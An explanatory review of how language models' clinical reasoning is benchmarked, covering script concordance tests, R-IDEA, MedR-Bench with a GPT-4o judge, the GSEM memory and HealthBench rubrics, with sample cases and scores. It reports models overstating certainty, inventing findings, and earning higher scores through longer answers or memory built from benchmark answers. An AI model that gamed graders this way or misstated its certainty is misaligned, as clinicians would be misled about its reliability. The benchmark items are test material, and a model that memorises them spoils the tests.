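The script concordance test measures how a person revises a judgment when new information arrives. Each item describes an uncertain situation, proposes a diagnosis or an action, and adds one finding. The person then rates how strongly the finding counts against or for the proposal, on a five-point scale from −2 to +2. The task is not strictly open-ended because the answer choices are fixed, but no single answer is correct.

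An item about the breathless woman might propose pulmonary embolism and add that her D-dimer test is normal. Ten physicians on a reference panel answer first. Six choose −1, because the result makes a clot less likely. Three choose 0, because the test is a poor guide so soon after surgery, and one chooses −2. As *Online clinical reasoning assessment with the Script Concordance test* explains, the credit for an answer is the number of panel members who chose it, divided by the number who chose the most popular answer:

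| Answer | Panel members | Credit |
|---|---|---|
| −2 | 1 | 1/6 = 0.17 |
| −1 | 6 | 6/6 = 1 |
| 0 | 3 | 3/6 = 0.50 |
| +1 or +2 | 0 | 0 |

The final score is the average credit over all items, as a percentage. This method preserves real disagreement among experts, which an ordinary answer key would hide. It also makes a perfect score nearly impossible. A physician picked at random from this panel would average 0.6 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.17, or about 0.77, on the item. A script concordance score of 77% therefore doesn't mean the same thing as 77% on a licensing exam.

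The panel determines what counts as a good answer. In *Pain Management in Older Adults*, for example, 13 geriatricians provided the scoring key, and the scores measured agreement with their pooled opinion rather than an outside standard. *Impact of panelists' experience on script concordance test scores of medical students* scored the same answers from 985 French students against different panels. The median score was 69.1 with a panel of 20 residents, 67.1 with 20 less experienced physicians and 65.4 with 20 experienced ones. With panels of ten, the gap between the resident and experienced-physician panels grew to about six points.

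The test also covers only one step, which Fournier, Demeester and Charlin (2008) describe in *Script Concordance Tests* as interpreting data. They acknowledge that the link between matching the experts and using information well is an inference. Someone who chooses −1 for a bad reason gets full credit, and test-takers never have to suggest embolism themselves.

In 2025 McCoy and colleagues turned the method into a public benchmark for language models, with 750 items from ten international sets. They compared ten models, all from 2025 or earlier, with students, residents and attending physicians (those who have finished their training). Even the models trained to reason at length scored much lower than they do on multiple-choice exams. Part of that gap comes from the scoring, as the 77% example shows, so the pattern of the answers is more informative. The models chose −2 and +2 too often and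 hardly ever chose 0. A model that treats the normal D-dimer as ruling out a clot would get 0.17 on the item above, and a doctor who did the same might cancel the scan. Jiang and colleagues, who summarise the results, suggest that training models to reason step by step may encourage them to commit to an answer too early. That is plausible, but a comparison of finished models cannot show what caused this pattern.

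### Chatbots against residents and attending physicians

Cabral and colleagues published an early comparison using R-IDEA in *JAMA Internal Medicine* in 2024. A chatbot based on GPT-4, a model from 2023, worked through teaching cases from NEJM Healer, which present patient information in stages. Residents and attending physicians did the same. Physicians scored the write-ups, and the chatbot scored higher than both groups. Buckley and colleagues later rescored the answers with a language model they had trained to imitate physician graders, and the chatbot again scored higher than the attending physicians.

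How much R-IDEA scores show about reasoning is debatable. In Buckley and colleagues' collection, which mixes human and model answers, physicians gave the NEJM Healer write-ups 86% of the maximum on average, while the real hospital notes in the R-IDEA study averaged under 58%. People probably write more fully for a study than on a busy ward, and a tidy teaching case is easier to summarise than a real patient's. The high Healer scores also leave little room for a newer model to score above an older one, even if it reasons better.

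Brodeur and colleagues went much further in a 2026 *Science* paper, which reported five experiments on written cases and one on real emergency patients. They ran the models between September 2024 and August 2025. Most experiments used OpenAI's o1-preview, released in September 2024, and the emergency experiment used its successor, o1, released that December. Newer models had surpassed both by the time the study was published.

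On R-IDEA, o1-preview scored higher than GPT-4 and the physicians. But the physicians' scores came from Cabral's study, and four of the other experiments also took their human scores from earlier publications. In *Enumeration Versus Reasoning in Large Language Model AI Clinical Benchmarks*, a critique that also appeared as a letter on the *Science* website, the Substack writer allenlimd objects that graders may have become stricter or more lenient since those earlier studies. The size of the model's lead is therefore uncertain.

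The critique's main complaint is that the scoring favours long answers. o1-preview's first diagnosis was correct in 66.3% of 101 published NEJM cases, but its top ten included the correct one in 81.2%. Another part of the study graded the model's plan for the next tests from 0 to 2. For a patient who turned out to have Crohn's disease, an inflammation of the bowel, o1-preview proposed more than 30 tests, including a bone marrow biopsy, and four specialist consultations. The plan still scored 1, or "helpful", although ordering all of that for one patient would cause harm, delay and great expense.

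By contrast, the model had little or no lead where length helped less. It was not significantly better than GPT-4, residents or attending physicians at including the diagnoses that a doctor must not miss. On a set of diagnostic cases that had never been public, it did not significantly outperform physicians who used ordinary references (p = 0.055) or GPT-4 (p = 0.076). allenlimd takes this pattern as evidence that the type of rubric explains much of the model's advantage. The argument is reasonable but not conclusive. Both p-values only just miss the usual threshold of 0.05, so they are weak evidence that the model had no lead. The complaint also applies only partly to R-IDEA, which stops counting after two findings per part, though a long answer is still more likely than a short one to include two.

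The emergency experiment avoids the problem of old human scores by giving o1 and two attending physicians the same cases, the 76 from Beth Israel Deaconess mentioned earlier. The graders did not know who had written which answer. The record contained only the patient's complaint, vital signs and a nurse's note at triage, and the full work-up by admission.

| Correct diagnosis | o1 (December 2024) | Physician 1 | Physician 2 |
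|---|---|---|---|
| At triage | 67.1% | 55.3% | 50.0% |
| At admission | 81.6% | 78.9% | 69.7% |

o1 correctly diagnosed nine more patients than the better of the two physicians at triage, and two more at admission. The critique concludes that the model has an advantage when information is scarce. Buckley and colleagues, some of whom worked on the original study, more cautiously describe o1 as on par with the physicians at every stage. The study had 76 patients and two physicians, too few to tell which description is better. The scores also measure only the diagnosis, not the reasoning behind it. Both o1 and the physicians worked from text, whereas a doctor in the emergency room can see how ill a patient looks.

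### When good explanations accompany wrong diagnoses

None of these comparisons shows how much reasoning scores depend on the diagnosis being right. *CLExEval* (Ajmal, Roy and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 40 rare cases. Clinicians prepared five versions of each case, ranging from the complete report to one without most of the important clues. Two small models from 2024, GPT-4o-mini and HuatuoGPT-o1-8B, answered the cases, and physicians scored each answer from 0 to 1 on seven qualities, including the precision of the diagnosis, the depth of its justification and the clarity of the writing.

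GPT-4o-mini's diagnostic accuracy fell from 95.0% to 32.5% as clues were removed. On the versions with the fewest clues, its average score was 0.453 for precision but still 0.881 for communication. A single overall score for all seven qualities would hide this gap. Its justifications also kept scoring above 0.5 when the diagnosis was wrong. A doctor with too little information can also argue well for a wrong diagnosis, so these scores aren't necessarily grading errors. But a good doctor would then express less confidence, and Ajmal and colleagues found that GPT-4o-mini often remained confident. Both models are now well out of date, so the figures are weak evidence about current systems.

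### What existing instruments miss

In their October 2026 review, Jiang and colleagues divided clinical reasoning into six parts and looked for instruments that measure each one in a model's answers. They found no instrument that covers all six. One reviewer selected the sources and did not keep a full record of the searches, so the review may have missed some instruments.

Existing tools cover two parts of the reasoning fairly well. IDEA, R-IDEA and ART address the problem representation, and they and several newer benchmarks address the choice between diagnoses and the plan for the patient. But Jiang and colleagues caution that nobody has yet established how reliable R-IDEA is for grading language models. The evidence that it is reliable comes from notes written by human trainees.

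Reasoning over time is harder to score. The TIMER-Eval benchmark asks questions about long patient records and checks whether the model puts events in order and identifies trends. It does not test whether the model accounts for later entries that cancel earlier ones. If a record lists a penicillin allergy in 2019 and an allergy clinic disproves it in 2024, a model that reports both entries in the right order still misleads the doctor if it doesn't say that the second cancels the first.

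Du and colleagues measured whether models preserve the source text's level of certainty about a diagnosis. The models did so less than half the time, sometimes turning a "possible" finding into a definite one. The benchmark MamaBench tests counterfactual reasoning, which means working out how a conclusion would change if a fact were different. It uses 217 pairs of cases about mothers and children, in which changing one detail changes the correct diagnosis. Some models still gave the original diagnosis after the change. Both tests use short texts, and neither provides a rubric for free-text reasoning about a record that grows over months.

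Coverage is weakest for faithfulness, the degree to which expressed reasoning reflects what produced the answer. The review found only one clinical study that tested it directly, and that study used multiple-choice questions. R-IDEA and ART can't measure faithfulness because both are based on the assumption that what people write or say fairly represents their reasoning.

Grading only the final answer can miss weaknesses in earlier reasoning, as a study by Rao and colleagues shows. They took 21 models through 29 standard cases, one stage at a time. The models did best on the final diagnosis and management and worst on the early differential, where they tended to settle on one diagnosis while several were still plausible.

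### A broader rubric, still untested

*A Proposed Rubric for Evaluating Expressed Clinical Reasoning* (Jiang, Ibrahim and Teo, 2026), by the same team and first published in September, sets out seven domains: factual accuracy, the reasoning process, diagnostic reasoning, reasoning over time, uncertainty, safety and communication. Most domains have several parts, which graders score from 1 to 5 using written descriptions. For factual accuracy, an answer with "plausible but unsupported fabrications" gets a 2, or a 1 if a false statement could directly harm the patient. The second write-up about the breathless woman, which got full marks on R-IDEA, would fail on factual accuracy because of its invented fever.

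Graders must also judge a differential by the information available to the model at the time. If the evidence at triage favoured pneumonia, a model that ranked it first loses no points if a later scan shows a clot. A model that could have asked for essential information but didn't can score at most 2 for information seeking, however many other useful questions it asked.

The most important addition is a separate flag for dangerous errors. Before anyone reads the answers, the people who prepare a case write down which actions or omissions would be unacceptable, such as sending this woman home. An answer that makes one of these errors gets the flag, whatever its other scores. The flag is separate because a dangerous error may barely lower the average score. Under the weighting Jiang and colleagues suggest for diagnostic tasks, safety counts for 10%, so an answer with a 1 for safety and a 5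 for everything else would still average 4.6 out of 5.

Grading this thoroughly takes a lot of work. The scoring sheet has 24 entries for each answer, against four for R-IDEA, although graders can skip those that don't apply. Clinicians also have to prepare a key for each case in advance. No one has yet tested whether physicians using the rubric agree with each other, or whether its scores predict anything about patient care. Agreement may be a problem, because trained examiners reached only fair to good agreement with a later version of ART, one of the proposal's main sources. Jiang and colleagues recommend a pilot on 10 to 20 cases before anyone uses the rubric widely.

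## How does MedR-Bench score reasoning step by step, and what did it find?

MedR-Bench replaces the physician grader with a language model. In *Quantifying the Reasoning Abilities of LLMs on Real-world Clinical Cases*, Qiu, Wu and colleagues (2025) divided each response into steps and had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, judge the steps one at a time.

MedR-Bench tested five models in early 2025. When given every test result, the models usually found the diagnosis. When they had to request tests themselves, they asked for fewer than half of the tests in the published reports. GPT-4o, which graded the treatment plans, accepted at most 31% of them. A 2026 paper reports 94.59% on the same treatment task, but more than half of the increase came from giving the model notes on other cases from the benchmark.

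### From case reports to test cases

The cases come from reports in PubMed Central, a free online archive of biomedical articles. Qiu and colleagues used only reports published after July 2024, so that the models were unlikely to have seen them in training. The training data for OpenAI's o3-mini and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking end before then, but the makers of the other three models had not disclosed their cutoff dates.

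This left 3,817 reports. GPT-4o discarded those unrelated to diagnosing or treating a patient and rewrote the rest in a fixed format. The finished benchmark has 1,453 cases, 957 on diagnosis and 496 on treatment. They cover 13 body systems, and 656 involve a rare disease.

Each case has a patient summary, a reference answer and reference reasoning. GPT-4o wrote the reference reasoning by summarizing the case report's discussion section, where doctors explain how they reached the diagnosis or why they chose the treatment. For treatment cases, GPT-4o had to state the reference answer in one sentence and leave out the patient's outcome.

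One diagnosis case is about a three-week-old girl with vomiting, lethargy and skin that had been darkening since birth. Her blood sugar and sodium were low, an ultrasound showed enlarged adrenal glands, and a genetic test found a mutation in the StAR gene. The reference answer is congenital lipoid adrenal hyperplasia, an inherited disorder that stops the adrenal glands from making their hormones. The reference reasoning explains why the doctors suspected the adrenal glands and how they excluded more common disorders of the same kind.

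### Requesting tests, diagnosing and treating

MedR-Bench follows a patient's care through three stages. In the first, the model gets the summary without any test results and has to choose which tests to request. GPT-4o has the results and supplies the ones requested. The model sends a single list of requests or, in a second version of the task, can keep making requests for up to five rounds.

If the report doesn't mention a test, GPT-4o replies that no information is available. That reply is the kind of hint that Microsoft's researchers removed from SDBench.

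GPT-4o then compares the model's requests with the tests in the report. Recall is the share of the report's tests that the model requested, and precision is the share of the model's requests that match a test in the report.

In the second stage, the model gives one final diagnosis after one round of requests, after up to five rounds, or with all the recorded results supplied. GPT-4o judges whether the answer names the same disease as the reference. It accepts synonyms and correct diagnoses that include extra complications. The answer doesn't have to include the cause of the disease, so this rule is more forgiving than Microsoft's five-point scale.

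For treatment planning, the model receives everything, including the correct diagnosis, and proposes a treatment. GPT-4o accepts a plan that means the same as the recorded treatment or includes it along with additional care. Otherwise, GPT-4o reads a summary of web pages about the disease and can accept the plan if those pages support it.

### How the Reasoning Evaluator scores a response

Qiu and colleagues call their scoring program the Reasoning Evaluator. Each tested model is instructed to write its reasoning as numbered steps. GPT-4o then makes three checks.

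It first sorts the steps into four types. In a response about the breathless woman with the new knee, "her pulse is 112" would be a citation, because it only repeats the case. Saying again that she probably has a clot would be a repetition. A comment on how common cat allergies are would be a redundancy, because it adds information that doesn't help with the diagnosis. "Her recent operation makes a clot more likely" would be reasoning, the only type that counts as effective.

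GPT-4o next checks the facts in each effective step. It writes keywords for a search engine and summarises the first three results pages it opens. It then compares the step with this summary, the patient's case and the medical knowledge from its training, and labels the step correct or wrong. If these sources aren't enough to decide, it can run another search. Because GPT-4o has the patient's case, this check should catch the invented fever in the write-up that got full marks on R-IDEA.

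For the last check, GPT-4o divides the reference reasoning into at most ten steps, including the final diagnosis or treatment, and looks for each one in the response. It can mark a step as found if the response makes the same point or a related one, so a passing mention may be enough.

These verdicts produce three scores. Let N be the number of steps in the response and M the number of steps in the reference. For each step in the response, e is 1 if the step is effective, and c is 1 if it is both effective and correct. For each step in the reference, f is 1 if GPT-4o finds it in the response. All three are otherwise 0, and Σ means adding up the values. Suppose a response has 12 steps, of which ten are effective and nine of those are correct, and it contains six of the eight reference steps:

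| Score | Formula | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Efficiency | Σe / N | 10/12 = 83% |
| Factuality | Σc / Σe | 9/10 = 90% |
| Completeness | Σf / M | 6/8 = 75% |

Every step has the same weight. Imagine that the eight reference steps for the breathless woman are these:

1. Her recent operation raises the risk of a clot.
2. Sudden breathlessness with low oxygen points to the lungs or heart.
3. The swollen calf suggests a clot in the leg.
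4. Clear lungs make pneumonia less likely.
5. A normal heart tracing makes a heart attack less likely.
6. A normal blood count excludes anaemia.
7. The CT scan shows clots in the right lung.
8. The diagnosis is pulmonary embolism.

A response that omits steps 5 and 6 and one that omits steps 6 and 7 both have a completeness of 75%, although the second never mentions the scan that proved the diagnosis.

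Factuality has the same weakness. A wrong figure for how often clots follow knee surgery lowers the score by one step in ten. So does the far more dangerous claim that a normal D-dimer test would rule out a clot in this patient. Jiang and colleagues proposed a separate flag for dangerous errors, but MedR-Bench doesn't have one.

A model can also raise its factuality score by writing more. If one of its ten effective steps is false, it scores 90%. Adding ten true, effective steps raises the score to 95%, even though the false step remains.

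### What five models scored in early 2025

All five models were reasoning models, trained to work through a problem at length before answering. DeepSeek-R1 was the largest of the three whose size is public. Baichuan-M1, the smallest of those three, was the only one built for medicine. Newer models have since replaced all of them.

| Model (early 2025) | Test recall, one round | Test precision, one round | Diagnosis, one round | Diagnosis, up to five rounds | Diagnosis, all tests supplied | Treatment |
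|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 43.61% | 31.50% | 71.79% | 76.18% | 89.76% | 30.51% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 43.12% | 22.77% | 68.55% | 68.76% | 86.83% | 25.66% |
| o3-mini | 38.47% | 33.75% | 64.99% | 67.19% | 83.91% | 27.03% |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | 39.90% | 24.43% | 63.74% | 74.71% | 85.06% | 20.89% |
| Baichuan-M1 | 37.88% | 41.78% | 66.77% | 61.23% | 84.43% | 30.65% |

DeepSeek-R1 made the most correct diagnoses in all three conditions. It reached 89.76% with all the results supplied, but 71.79% when it had one round to request them.

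The higher figure comes from a much easier task. For the newborn girl, the supplied results include the mutation in the StAR gene, so a model that knows which disease this mutation causes hardly needs the rest of the case. Qiu and colleagues say that diagnosis with all the tests supplied closely resembles answering multiple-choice questions, and suggest that this is why the models did so well at it.

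No model requested more than 43.61% of the recorded tests. Further rounds did not raise this share, and DeepSeek-R1's fell slightly, to 40.67%. The models often requested results they already had, or tests that GPT-4o had just reported as unavailable. But four of the five diagnosed more patients correctly after several rounds, and QwQ's accuracy rose by 11 percentage points. Qiu and colleagues think the models benefited from going over the same results again. Baichuan-M1's accuracy fell by more than five points, possibly because a small model could not handle the longer conversation.

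Recall is low partly because the benchmark gives every test in a case report equal weight. The newborn's report lists five: blood tests, hormone studies, an ultrasound, a genetic test and a brain scan. The brain scan showed damage from low blood sugar and didn't help identify the adrenal disease, but leaving it out lowers recall as much as leaving out the genetic test. Precision falls when a model requests a reasonable test that the report omits. DeepSeek-R1 requested the girl's level of ACTH, the hormone that stimulates the adrenal glands, and GPT-4o had no result to provide. A model with 44% recall therefore hasn't necessarily missed 56% of the tests its patient needed. But the models did miss some important tests, since their diagnoses were much better when they had every result.

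Accuracy was lowest in treatment planning, ranging from 20.89% to 30.65%. Qiu and colleagues report a further decline for rare diseases, where DeepSeek-R1 scored 27.27%. This is weak evidence of a real difference, because there are only 165 rare treatment cases and the score's 95% confidence interval, 20% to 34%, includes the model's overall result.

The reasoning scores are much higher. The table shows them for diagnosis with all tests supplied and for treatment planning.

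| Model (early 2025) | Diagnosis: efficiency | Diagnosis: factuality | Diagnosis: completeness | Treatment: efficiency | Treatment: factuality | Treatment: completeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 97.17% | 95.03% | 78.27% | 95.25% | 94.59% | 68.08% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 95.89% | 98.23% | 83.28% | 93.66% | 96.96% | 75.89% |
| o3-mini | 94.33% | 94.94% | 75.42% | 94.67% | 96.77% | 70.63% |
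| QwQ-32B-Preview | 71.20% | 84.02% | 79.97% | 84.76% | 94.40% | 77.66% |
| Baichuan-M1 | 92.80% | 96.84% | 75.11% | 88.47% | 96.56% | 70.18% |

Most of what the models wrote was true, apart from QwQ's weaker result on diagnosis, but they left out between a sixth and a third of the reference steps. Qiu and colleagues call the models' reasoning "barely satisfactory" and conclude that the models frequently skip critical steps.

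Some of these steps were missing only from the final answer. DeepSeek-R1 produces a long thinking text and then summarises its reasoning in its answer, and the scores in the table are for the summary. When Qiu and colleagues scored the thinking text for the diagnosis cases, completeness rose from 78.27% to 90.79%, while efficiency fell from 97.17% to 89.73%. More than half of the missing steps were therefore in the thinking text, although a longer text is also more likely to contain something "related" to a reference step. Completeness depends partly on how much a model writes, and QwQ shows the same trade-off. It wrote at great length, had the lowest efficiency, and still found more of the reference steps for diagnosis than every model except Gemini.

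In treatment planning, the models with the most complete reasoning had the least accurate plans, judged against the doctors' treatment. QwQ and Gemini ranked first and second for completeness but last and second to last for accuracy. DeepSeek-R1 and Baichuan-M1 had the two lowest completeness scores and the two highest accuracy scores. Five models are too few to establish a general rule.

Reasoning scores also fell when the models had only the results from one round of requests. For four of the five models, completeness on the diagnosis cases dropped to between 51% and 55%, and factuality to between 83% and 89%. Qiu and colleagues suggest that missing results make models more likely to invent things. This is plausible for factuality, although QwQ's rose. The fall in completeness is harder to interpret because the reference reasoning draws on the full set of results, including some that a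 model may not have received.

MedR-Bench does not score completeness for test requests, because case reports rarely explain why doctors ordered each test. Factuality at this stage ranged from 94.87% to 98.75%. The paper's efficiency figures for rare diseases are hard to trust because those for test requests and for diagnosis after one round are identical to the last decimal, so one set is probably a copying error.

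### One model as writer, patient and judge

GPT-4o's verdicts determine every score above, so Qiu and colleagues had four independent evaluators check samples of them. There were 100 cases for each type of verdict:

| GPT-4o's task | Verdicts the evaluators confirmed |
|---|---|
| Deciding whether a step is effective | 98% |
| Deciding whether a step is correct | 99% |
| Finding a reference step in the response | 90% |
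| Marking a diagnosis | 96% |
| Marking a treatment plan | 84% |

The 99% figure is weak evidence that GPT-4o can recognise a false step. About 95% of the models' effective steps were correct by GPT-4o's count, so a judge that approved every step would score nearly as high. The researchers would have to report how many of the false steps GPT-4o caught. The evaluators also checked verdicts that GPT-4o had already given, and people who see a verdict first may be more inclined to agree with it.

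The result for treatment is more worrying, because GPT-4o misjudged 16 plans in 100. With that error rate, a measured accuracy of 30% could mean a true accuracy anywhere from 14%, if every error was a bad plan accepted, to 46%, if every error was a good plan rejected. GPT-4o probably made both kinds of error, but the paper doesn't report how many of each.

These checks cover GPT-4o only as a judge. It also wrote the cases and supplied the test results, and mistakes in those roles can affect the whole benchmark. If GPT-4o misread a report and put a wrong finding into the reference reasoning, a model that reasoned correctly would get a lower completeness score, and an evaluator comparing its response with that reference would agree with the score. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that the automatic conversion may have introduced errors.

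The judge, GPT-4o, may also score models higher if their writing resembles its own. Any such bias should have helped o3-mini, since OpenAI made both models. But o3-mini's completeness scores were among the lowest for diagnosis and in the middle for treatment, which suggests that the bias was small if it existed at all.

The discussion sections of case reports are an imperfect source for reference reasoning because they leave out some of what the doctors thought at the bedside. Qiu and colleagues argue that the steps a report includes are the essential ones, but the newborn's case is an exception. One of her reference steps is that early investigations ruled out sepsis and meningitis, but the summary given to the models doesn't mention those investigations. A model could say that sepsis was worth considering, but it had no results with which to exclude it. A model also gets no credit for completeness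 when it makes a sound argument that the doctors didn't publish, though the argument can still count towards efficiency and factuality.

GPT-4o's instructions may have added to the problem. It was told to give a full differential diagnosis, excluding one disease after another. Many published discussions aren't organised this way, so GPT-4o had to rearrange them and may have filled gaps.

The main difficulty in grading treatment plans is that each case has one reference answer, so a plan that differs from it can be marked incorrect. In a MedR-Bench case used in *GSEM* (Han, Fan and colleagues, 2026), a 49-year-old man had severe abdominal injuries and unstable circulation, and the head of his pancreas was beyond repair. The reference treatment includes removing the head of the pancreas in an emergency operation. One AI system proposed repairing the torn vein and controlling the other bleeding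 first, draining the area around the pancreas, and reconstructing it 24 to 48 hours later. *GSEM* lists this answer as incorrect.

Surgeons often operate in stages when a patient is too unstable for a long procedure, so trauma specialists could reasonably disagree about which plan was better. MedR-Bench allows its judge to accept an alternative that web pages support, but three pages may contain little about an unusual combination of injuries. The roughly 30% accuracy therefore measures how often a model chose the treatment the patient's own doctors chose, with some allowance for other options. A physician panel might have accepted many more of the plans.

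### From 30% to 94% on treatment

In *Medmarks*, Warner, Grandhi and colleagues (2026) later ran newer models on all 1,453 cases as part of a collection of 30 medical benchmarks. They used two new judges, GPT-5 mini and either Gemini 3 Flash Preview or Grok 4.1 Fast, so that the scores would not depend on how one model grades. They chose the judges by having people compare candidates' verdicts without knowing which judge had given which, concentrating on the answers that the candidates disagreed about most.

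Of the twelve models tested on the open-ended benchmarks, GPT-5.2 had the highest average win rate at 63.9%, followed by GPT-5.1 at 62.4% and the medical model Baichuan M3 at 56.8%. A win rate is the share of comparisons with other models that a model wins, averaged over the benchmarks with somewhat more weight for the larger ones. Gemini 3 Pro Preview ranked first on the tasks with checkable answers, most of them multiple-choice, but eighth on the open-ended ones. Because these rankings are relative and combine MedR-Bench with several other benchmarks, they don't show whether treatment accuracy on MedR-Bench was still near 30%.

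Warner and colleagues also observe that some new models, used as judges, can correct poor reference answers, which they call both a benefit and an issue. On a benchmark like MedR-Bench, such a judge could pass a good treatment plan even though the reference names a different one. But the score would depend on the judge's own assessment of the treatment as well as the reference, and a judge that wrongly rejected a good reference would pass a bad plan.

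Han and colleagues report the most striking later result. DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 94.22% on diagnosis and 94.59% on treatment when it used GSEM, a memory they developed. They held back 329 diagnosis cases and 148 treatment cases from MedR-Bench for the test and built the memory from the rest.

To fill the memory, a model attempts each training case five times. The system summarises the successful attempts as advice for similar patients. One entry recommends surgery for a woman with a particular kind of ectopic pregnancy if drug treatment has failed and she is still in pain. When an attempt fails, the system compares it with a successful one, finds where they diverged, and stores a warning. The model consults the relevant entries when it gets a new case.

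| Model (March 2026) | Diagnosis, no memory | Diagnosis, with GSEM | Treatment, no memory | Treatment, with GSEM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 87.87% | 94.22% | 57.43% | 94.59% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 89.97% | 91.49% | 60.14% | 66.89% |

DeepSeek-V3.2 without a memory is the fairer comparison with the 2025 models, which had no access to other cases. The memory accounts for 37 of the 64 percentage points between DeepSeek-R1's 30.51% and the 94.59% that DeepSeek-V3.2 scored with a memory. The model may have learned useful medicine from the memory, but it may also have learned what kinds of treatment MedR-Bench counts as correct, because the successes and failures in the memory were defined by the benchmark's reference answers.

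The memory's effect also depended on the model. It added 37 points for DeepSeek-V3.2 and fewer than seven for Qwen3.5-35B. When Han and colleagues had Qwen select the memory entries and DeepSeek write the answers, treatment accuracy was 95.95%. With the roles reversed, it was 61.49%. They attribute this to the demands that treatment planning places on the model writing the answer. That may be right, but Qwen scored slightly higher than DeepSeek without the memory, which would be hard to explain if Qwen simply lacked ability.

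The remaining 27 points, from 30.51% to 57.43%, could come from a better model, an easier set of cases or more generous grading. An easier set of cases is the least likely explanation. If Han and colleagues picked their 148 treatment cases at random from the 496, DeepSeek-R1's score on those cases would rarely differ from its score on all 496 by more than about six points.

Grading is a plausible explanation for why DeepSeek-V3.2 scored nearly twice as high as DeepSeek-R1 on treatment but no better on diagnosis. The models that wrote the answers, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Qwen3.5-35B, also served as the judges in place of GPT-4o. A more lenient judge would produce this pattern, because grading treatment leaves much more room for judgment than grading diagnosis. The same pattern would appear if newer models had improved mainly at treatment, since diagnosis scores already had little room to rise. DeepSeek-V3.2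 may also have seen some of the case reports or benchmark in training, since it came out after they were public.

Han and colleagues did not rerun the 2025 models, so their results can't separate these explanations. Someone else could do so without rerunning the models, because Qiu and colleagues published the responses of all five. Grading DeepSeek-R1's old plans for the same 148 cases with the new judge would show how much of the increase comes from the grading.

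The judge's accuracy matters even more when scores are high. At 94.59%, only eight of the 148 plans failed. If the new judge made mistakes as often as GPT-4o did on treatment, it would misjudge about 24 plans. Han and colleagues say their method still needs validation in more realistic settings, ideally with expert assessment.

DeepSeek-V3.2 also judged the reasoning. With GSEM, DeepSeek-V3.2 diagnosed 94.22% of cases correctly and had a factuality of 85.2%. With A-Mem, another memory system, it diagnosed almost as many correctly (93.62%), but its factuality was only 61.0%, meaning that the judge rejected well over a third of the factual steps behind those diagnoses. The same judge scored both, so a stricter standard can't explain the difference.

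## How do rubrics of many weighted criteria work?

MedR-Bench compares a treatment plan with the one the patient's own doctors chose. A rubric of many criteria instead lists what a good response should contain and what it must avoid, so two different plans can both score well. The best-known rubrics of this kind are HealthBench's, which OpenAI released in May 2025.

On a newer version of HealthBench for clinicians, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 64.7 out of 100 in September 2026, while physicians had scored 43.7 that April. But only about half of that test covers diagnosis or management. Long answers also score higher, by enough to change the ranking of OpenAI's own models on the original HealthBench.

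### Points and penalties

HealthBench contains 5,000 realistic conversations about health, each ending with a message that the model being tested must answer. A group of 262 physicians wrote 48,562 criteria, about ten for each conversation. According to TechRound, a criterion adds up to 10 points, or subtracts points if it describes something that would mislead the user. GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025, checks separately whether the answer meets each criterion.

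Suppose the breathless woman with the new knee types her symptoms into a chatbot, and a physician has written four criteria for the reply:

| Criterion | Points | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| Tells her to go to an emergency department now | +10 | Yes |
| Explains that a clot in the lung is possible so soon after surgery | +7 | No |
| Uses plain language | +5 | Yes |
| Tells her to take her husband's blood thinner first | −8 | Yes |

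A response "meets" a negative criterion by making the error it describes. The example response earns 10 + 5 − 8 = 7 points. A perfect response would earn all the positive points and avoid the penalty, so the maximum is 10 + 7 + 5 = 22 and the score is 7/22, or 32%. A model's overall score is the average of its scores over all conversations (*TheraAgent*, 2026), so a conversation with few available points counts as much as one with many.

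A reply that explains the clot in plain language but never tells her to go to hospital scores 12/22, or 55%. Many doctors would rank it below the first reply despite its higher score, because the first at least gets her to people who can treat her. Cutting the penalty from 8 points to 2 would reverse the rubric's ranking. The physician who writes the rubric chooses the size of the penalty, and the formula lets points earned elsewhere offset a dangerous error or omission.

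Digital Health Insights describes a real example, a question about how to help an unresponsive neighbour. The response scored 77%, partly because it opened with clear advice to call the emergency services and explained what to tell them.

This tests one urgent decision, but much of HealthBench is less directly about diagnosis and treatment. HTN's *OpenAI introduces HealthBench benchmark for evaluating capabilities of health AI systems* (2025) lists emergency referrals, health data tasks, global health and seeking missing context among its subjects. The criteria cover accuracy and completeness, but also communication, awareness of context and following instructions, so a model can gain points by writing more clearly without getting better at diagnosis. The evaluation of TheraAgent, a system for planning treatment, used a selected subset of HealthBench.

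Separate scores for each subject and quality would help, but many users of the benchmark may never see them. The UK AI Security Institute's *HealthBench* page documents an independent version of the test that reports these scores only if the user asks for them.

### Clinicians' own conversations

OpenAI released HealthBench Professional in April 2026. OpenMFM's *HealthBench Professional* (2026), a review of OpenAI's paper, reports that 190 physicians in 50 countries contributed to the test. Some used ChatGPT for their ordinary clinical, academic or research work. Others tried to make it fail, and their attempts make up about a third of the final test. The physician who held each conversation also wrote its rubric, with criteria worth between −10 and +10 points. Other physicians then reviewed the conversation and rubric and settled any ambiguities.

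OpenAI kept 525 of 15,079 candidate conversations for HealthBench Professional, and made difficult ones about 3.5 times as common as they had been among the candidates. A score of 45 therefore doesn't mean that a model fails at more than half of what clinicians ask it. For the same reason, scores on HealthBench Professional can't be compared with scores on the original HealthBench.

For the human baseline, OpenAI gave each task to a physician in a relevant specialty, who had unlimited time and could search the internet but couldn't use AI. This is a much fairer comparison than Microsoft's in 2025, when generalists had to diagnose rare diseases without looking anything up. OpenAI tested ChatGPT for Clinicians, a version of the chatbot for health professionals, running on GPT-5.4. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks* gives the overall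 scores, and OpenMFM gives the scores for each type of task.

| Type of task (April 2026) | Tasks | Physicians | GPT-5.4 | ChatGPT for Clinicians |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Care consultations | 256 | 42.7 | about 51 | 51.0 |
| Writing and documentation | 142 | 32.1 | 34.6 | 64.1 |
| Medical research | 78 | 56.3 | 58.1 | 67.0 |
| All tasks | 525 | 43.7 | 48.1 | 59.0 |

Only the care consultations, which make up 49% of the test, are about diagnosis, treatment and other management. The clinician version did no better than plain GPT-5.4 on these. Its overall lead, 59.0 to 48.1, came from other work, especially writing notes, summaries and messages to patients, so a hospital that wants help with diagnosis would learn little from it.

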